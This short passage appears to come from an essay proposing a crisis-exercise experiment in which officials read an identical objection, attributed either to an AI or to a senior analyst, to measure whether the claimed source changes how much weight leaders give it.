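Governments could test whether their own officials heed an objection more or less when they think an AI wrote it. In a crisis exercise, participants would estimate a plan's chance of success before and after reading an objection. Everyone would read the same objection, but the organizers would tell half of them that an AI wrote it and half that a senior analyst did, then reveal the real source afterwards. With enough former ministers and generals taking part, this would come much closer to measuring how leaders respond than experiments with aircraft silhouettes or lottery prizes can. Running the test before a real decision would be better still, but few ministers would want a written record of their doubts about a war they went on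 to support.
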